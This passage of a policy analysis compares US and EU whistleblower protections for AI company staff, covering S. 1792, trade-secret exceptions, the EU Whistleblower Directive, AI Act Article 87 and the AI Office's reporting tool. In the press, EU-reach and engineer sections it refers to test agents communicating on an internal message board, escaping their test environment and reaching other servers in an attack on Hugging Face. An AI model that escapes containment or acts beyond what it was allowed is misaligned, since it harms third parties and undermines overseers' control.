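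Gitau and colleagues make many further suggestions, including letting AI staff on work visas remain in the United States while their complaints are pending. Many AI staff hold such visas and can lose the right to stay if they are dismissed, which double back pay does not restore. Gitau and colleagues would also fine a company that retaliates up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue for each violation, since the bill contains no fine.

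### The case for a narrower law

An employer could dislike the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" as much as the whistleblowers' advocates do, because engineers make hundreds of judgements about which test results deserve attention, and a jury could use the phrase to second-guess them. Deleting it would remove that uncertainty, but would also protect staff who report a danger that the company is already handling well. This drawback seems acceptable, because officials who receive such a report can ask the company what it is doing and close the matter.

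Some employees might abuse the law. A programmer who expects to lose his job for poor work could email his manager about an AI danger and later call the dismissal retaliation. He would still need reasonable grounds for his concern, and a company that had warned him in writing about his work before the email should be able to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway.

Gitau and colleagues propose making such claims easier by having courts presume retaliation whenever a punishment follows within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer shows otherwise. A safety employee who makes a protected report every eight weeks would always have the presumption in her favour. The bill already requires an employer to meet a demanding standard of proof once the report has contributed to the punishment, so the presumption seems less urgent than protection for equity.

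The bill could also duplicate other laws. An accountant who reports ordinary tax fraud committed with AI software could claim protection under the bill, because the fraud breaks federal law and involves AI. Congress could limit the bill to frontier developers, but then it would no longer help the nurse. Overlap mostly gives whistleblowers a choice of laws, though it also adds legal fees and some confusion about deadlines.

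Government secrets are a more serious worry. AI companies do classified work, and details of a model's ability to help with weapons could be dangerous even if they are not classified. The bill protects only a "lawful act", which should exclude illegal disclosures of classified information. But an employee could lawfully send sensitive but unclassified test results to any of the 535 members of Congress, whose offices may not store them securely. An agency with secure channels for such reports would reduce the risk.

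### Trade secrets

Companies legitimately fear that a disgruntled employee will pass their technology to a competitor. S. 1792 would not protect an employee who did this, because it covers only reports to the government or within the company. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the bill to California's law partly because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while protecting employers' legitimate interests.

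Existing law lets whistleblowers disclose trade secrets in some circumstances. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows companies to sue over stolen secrets in federal court, but it contains an exception that Grassley helped write. A person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A whistleblower may also use the secret in a lawsuit if the documents containing it are filed under seal. The exception gives immunity under federal and state trade secret law, and companies are supposed to mention it in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors.

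The proposed Act is much narrower than a right to warn. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or METR, forbid a company to dismiss the whistleblower, or excuse someone who broke into files to get the information. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law.

This could cause trouble for the engineer even if S. 1792 passed. Suppose she sends the Attorney General transcripts that reveal how OpenAI trains its agents. S. 1792 calls a badly handled danger an "AI violation" but does not make it illegal, so OpenAI could sue her and argue that the trade secret exception does not apply. It could also argue that her report was not a "lawful act", so S. 1792 does not protect her job either. A court might well reject this argument, since accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but she would be taking a risk. She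 could reduce the risk by describing the danger without attaching the transcripts, and leaving the agency to demand them. Congress could remove it by extending the exception to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

### Warnings to the press, and the 2024 letter

S. 1792 does not protect a warning to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent or officials have ignored it. Gitau and colleagues say that letting employees disclose information directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. That is true for most private employees, but federal employees are already free to do so if the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release. Chambers gave her warning to a newspaper. The bill uses the standard that protected her but limits who can receive a warning.

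The bill would enact only a small part of what the 2024 letter proposed. The letter's first principle would have stopped companies from forbidding criticism over risk-related concerns, but under the bill a company could still enforce a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee who criticised it in an interview.

The bill comes closest to meeting the second principle, because it protects people who take confidential concerns to regulators, or to directors with the authority to act. But it does not require an anonymous channel or cover reports to an independent expert organisation. It includes neither the third principle, on open criticism, nor the fourth, on going public after other processes fail.

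Gitau and colleagues would add something close to the fourth. They would protect staff who go public after reporting a concern and getting no adequate action within a reasonable time. Staff could also go public immediately if they reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that reporting it through the proper channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. The protection would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues point out that other jurisdictions already protect public warnings about some imminent dangers.

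## European Union law on reporting AI dangers

The European Union already protects some employees who warn the public. The Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*) protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, transport and privacy. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends that protection to people who report breaches of its rules.

Like most American whistleblower law, EU whistleblower law covers breaches of rules, not dangers in general. But the AI Act requires developers to manage the risks of their most capable models, so a company that ignores such a risk in Europe may be breaking the law.

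### When the protection began

A single sentence in the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, links the two laws. Under it, the Directive "shall apply" to the reporting of infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who report them. Like most of the Act, this provision took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the Directive did not automatically cover reports about the Act (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

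The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change that date or Article 87. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Staff can hardly report a company for breaching a duty that does not apply yet, so some of them have less to report than they would have had under the original Act. The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most at frontier developers.

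There may be a gap between the AI Act and the Directive. A directive requires governments to pass national laws to carry it out, and an employee sues her employer under those laws. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, includes a provision adding it to the Directive's list of covered laws. The AI Act has no such provision and only states that the Directive applies. If a country's whistleblower statute copies the list, an employer could argue that the statute does not cover the AI Act. A court might well reject this argument because the AI Act applies directly in every member state, but the point seems to be untested.

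### How a report works

The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. The breach can be at another organisation they deal with through work. If METR's team at Anthropic worked in the EU, the Directive would probably cover it. If Anthropic then ended the team's access because of a report, that might count as retaliation. The American bill, S. 1792, does not cover such evaluators.

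A breach is an unlawful act or omission, or one that would "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. The second part of this definition could cover a company that tests its model for a danger using a method that could never detect it. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. She may also report a breach that has not yet happened but is very likely to.

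Suppose an employee in Paris suspects that her company is hiding a serious flaw in its model.

1. She may report it inside the company or go straight to an authority. Governments must encourage staff to try the company first if it can fix the problem and they see no risk of retaliation, but she does not have to. Every company with at least 50 workers must have a channel.
2. The company or authority must normally acknowledge her report within seven days.
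3. The company then has up to three months to tell her what it is doing about the report and why. An authority also has three months, or six in justified cases.
4. If the company later demotes her and she sues, she has to prove only that she made the report and suffered harm. The court must presume that the demotion was retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds".

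OpenAI's policy does not promise to give reasons at the end of an AI safety review, so the third step can give its European staff more than the policy does. The fourth step is more generous to workers than the American rules, which require a worker to show first that the report contributed to the punishment. It also has no time limit, so, read literally, it could still let an employee who made a report in 2026 rely on the presumption after missing a promotion in 2029. A company that had documented poor work before the report would have a good defense, though much depends on what national courts accept as justified.

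Retaliation includes threats, bad references, blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. National law must provide full compensation, which should in principle include lost equity.

A confidentiality agreement cannot stop a protected report. The employee is not liable for disclosing confidential information, including trade secrets, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that this was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer could therefore hand over transcripts that show the breach, but not unrelated details of how the company trains its models. The Directive does not excuse a crime, such as hacking, committed to get the information.

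Employees cannot sign these rights away, and governments must penalise anyone who hinders or tries to hinder reporting. OpenAI might therefore have risked a penalty by giving its 2024 exit agreement to European staff, if the agreement discouraged them from reporting breaches. S. 1792 contains no such penalty.

### When staff may go public

An employee who reveals a breach to the public, for example through a newspaper, is protected if any one of these conditions holds:

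- she has reported the breach to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

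The fourth principle of the 2024 letter, which would protect staff who go public after other processes fail, is broader than the Directive in that it covers any risk-related concern. It would also let an employee go directly to the press if her company has no adequate anonymous channel. The Directive requires her to try an authority first, unless there is an emergency or she has good reason to think that reporting to an authority would be dangerous or useless. In an emergency, the Directive is more permissive than the letter because it lets her go public without trying anything else first.

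The emergency condition matters because the normal wait is long. If someone had reported OpenAI's message board to an authority on 27 June 2026, the authority would have had until at least late September to respond, but the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. An employee could reasonably call a danger imminent if they had evidence that agents were about to break out of their test environment, but probably not if they expected a model three generations from now to be uncontrollable.

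The rules on going public also differ from country to country. According to the guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, national laws often contain restrictions that make going public a last resort. Some of those restrictions may be unlawful, because governments can offer more protection than the Directive requires but not less. That may not help an employee who has already spoken to a journalist, because she generally cannot enforce a directive against a private employer and would have to persuade a judge to interpret national law in line with it.

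Some of the other differences are deliberate. EU law lets each country decide whether companies and authorities must follow up anonymous reports, how heavily to punish retaliation, and whether to give whistleblowers financial or psychological help. Several countries also missed the December 2021 deadline for passing their laws, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for doing so.

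Differences between national laws can also help whistleblowers. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act of 2014 covers workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, whether or not anyone has broken a law. This is close to the protection that the letter's signatories found missing.

### How a danger becomes a breach

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are powerful enough to cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

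Suppose a company's tests show that a model it sells in Europe can help attackers shut down hospital networks, and managers decide to do nothing. In the EU, an employee could report this as a failure to reduce a systemic risk. She would not have to predict more than 50 casualties, as she might in California. She could still have trouble if the managers had acted but she thought they had done too little, because the AI Act does not specify how much is enough.

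The AI Act is less clear about unreleased models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that come from a model's development, and it is unclear how the two provisions fit together.

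The Hugging Face attack raises the same problem, because the agents were being tested and most ran on an internal model. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents reached other people's servers. But OpenAI did not intend to test them there, and an accidental escape may not count as that kind of test.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according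 to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

### The engineer in Europe

Suppose the engineer who saw OpenAI's agents communicating in June 2026 had been working in the EU under a European contract. Article 87 was still more than a month from taking effect, so she would have needed another argument for protection. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025) argues that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. The Commission accepted only that existing law could protect some reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. Agents leaving notes on an internal server fit information security best, but not well, so she would have risked reporting without protection.

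If she had reported in June and OpenAI had dismissed her in September, it is unclear whether the new protection would have applied. Repeating the report after 2 August would have strengthened her position.

An engineer who saw the same messages today would have a better case, but she would have to present it differently. She should explain to the AI Office why she thinks OpenAI is failing to assess or reduce a systemic risk, or to keep a model secure, because saying only that the agents seem dangerous may not be enough. OpenAI would probably reply that the Act exempts tests of an unreleased model.

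She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information falls within the law, so she does not have to win that argument. The disagreement among specialists helps her, because a court would probably not call her reading unreasonable if experienced lawyers share it. This is still a prediction about how judges will apply rules that are four months old.

An employee who reports to the AI Office has the same protection as one who reports to a national authority. That protection does not cover a report to METR, which is neither her employer nor an authority. To be protected, she would probably have to argue that telling METR was a public disclosure and meet one of the conditions for going public.

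### The engineer in San Francisco

The AI Act applies to OpenAI, wherever the company is based, because it sells models in the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore report OpenAI to the AI Office for breaching the Act. But AIWI says the Directive's protection against retaliation covers only people whose contracts are under EU law, so OpenAI could dismiss her for the report without breaking European law.

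American law would not clearly protect the engineer either. SB 53 does not protect reports to a European regulator. The federal exception for trade secrets covers confidential disclosures to American officials, not European ones, so OpenAI could sue her for sending transcripts to Brussels. AIWI suggests that some American staff could get protection through the SEC's whistleblower programme if the company had misled its shareholders, but they would have to report to the SEC separately, and the engineer has no evidence that the company did so.

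The Directive has no specific rule for an engineer who has an Irish contract but spends two years in San Francisco, or for one who has a Californian contract but works from Lisbon. Whether the Directive protects them probably depends on which country's employment law governs the contract, and a court might have to decide that first.

This limits the Directive's value for frontier AI, because the best-known American developers do much of their research in the United States, and Google DeepMind is based in London, which is also outside the EU. The EU could extend its reach by barring any company that sells a powerful model in Europe from punishing staff anywhere in the world for reporting to the AI Office. A dismissed engineer in California would still struggle to get her job back through a European court, but the company would risk a fine in a large market.

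### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

Engineers in both places can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which the AI Office opened online in November 2025. It is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. The Commission also runs a complaints tool for the general public, but its users must identify themselves.

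Pingen reports that the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It promises an update on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Three designated staff members receive all reports, according to AIWI, and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

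AIWI praised these commitments but said it could not verify them in practice. It had also advised on the drafting, so it is not wholly independent. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* found that the software carries the copyright notice of EQS, which sells whistleblowing systems. A channel from an outside supplier with certified encryption is closer than an employer-run hotline to the "verifiably anonymous" channel that the 2024 letter requested. As with OpenAI's hotline, the contents of a report may still identify its author.

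The tool also accepts reports that the Directive does not protect. AIWI quotes an invitation to report activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", even if they may not violate the Act. An employee could easily assume that any such report is protected. If she reports only a danger and has no reasonable grounds to think that anyone is breaching EU law, anonymity may be her only protection.

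The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the tool or what came of their reports. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Outsiders don't know whether a tip from an employee prompted any of them.

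The office may also struggle to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Digital Omnibus allows officials to inspect a company's premises and question its staff about AI systems the company builds on its own models. However, they can enter only premises in the EU, so they could not inspect the San Francisco office where the engineer saw the messages.
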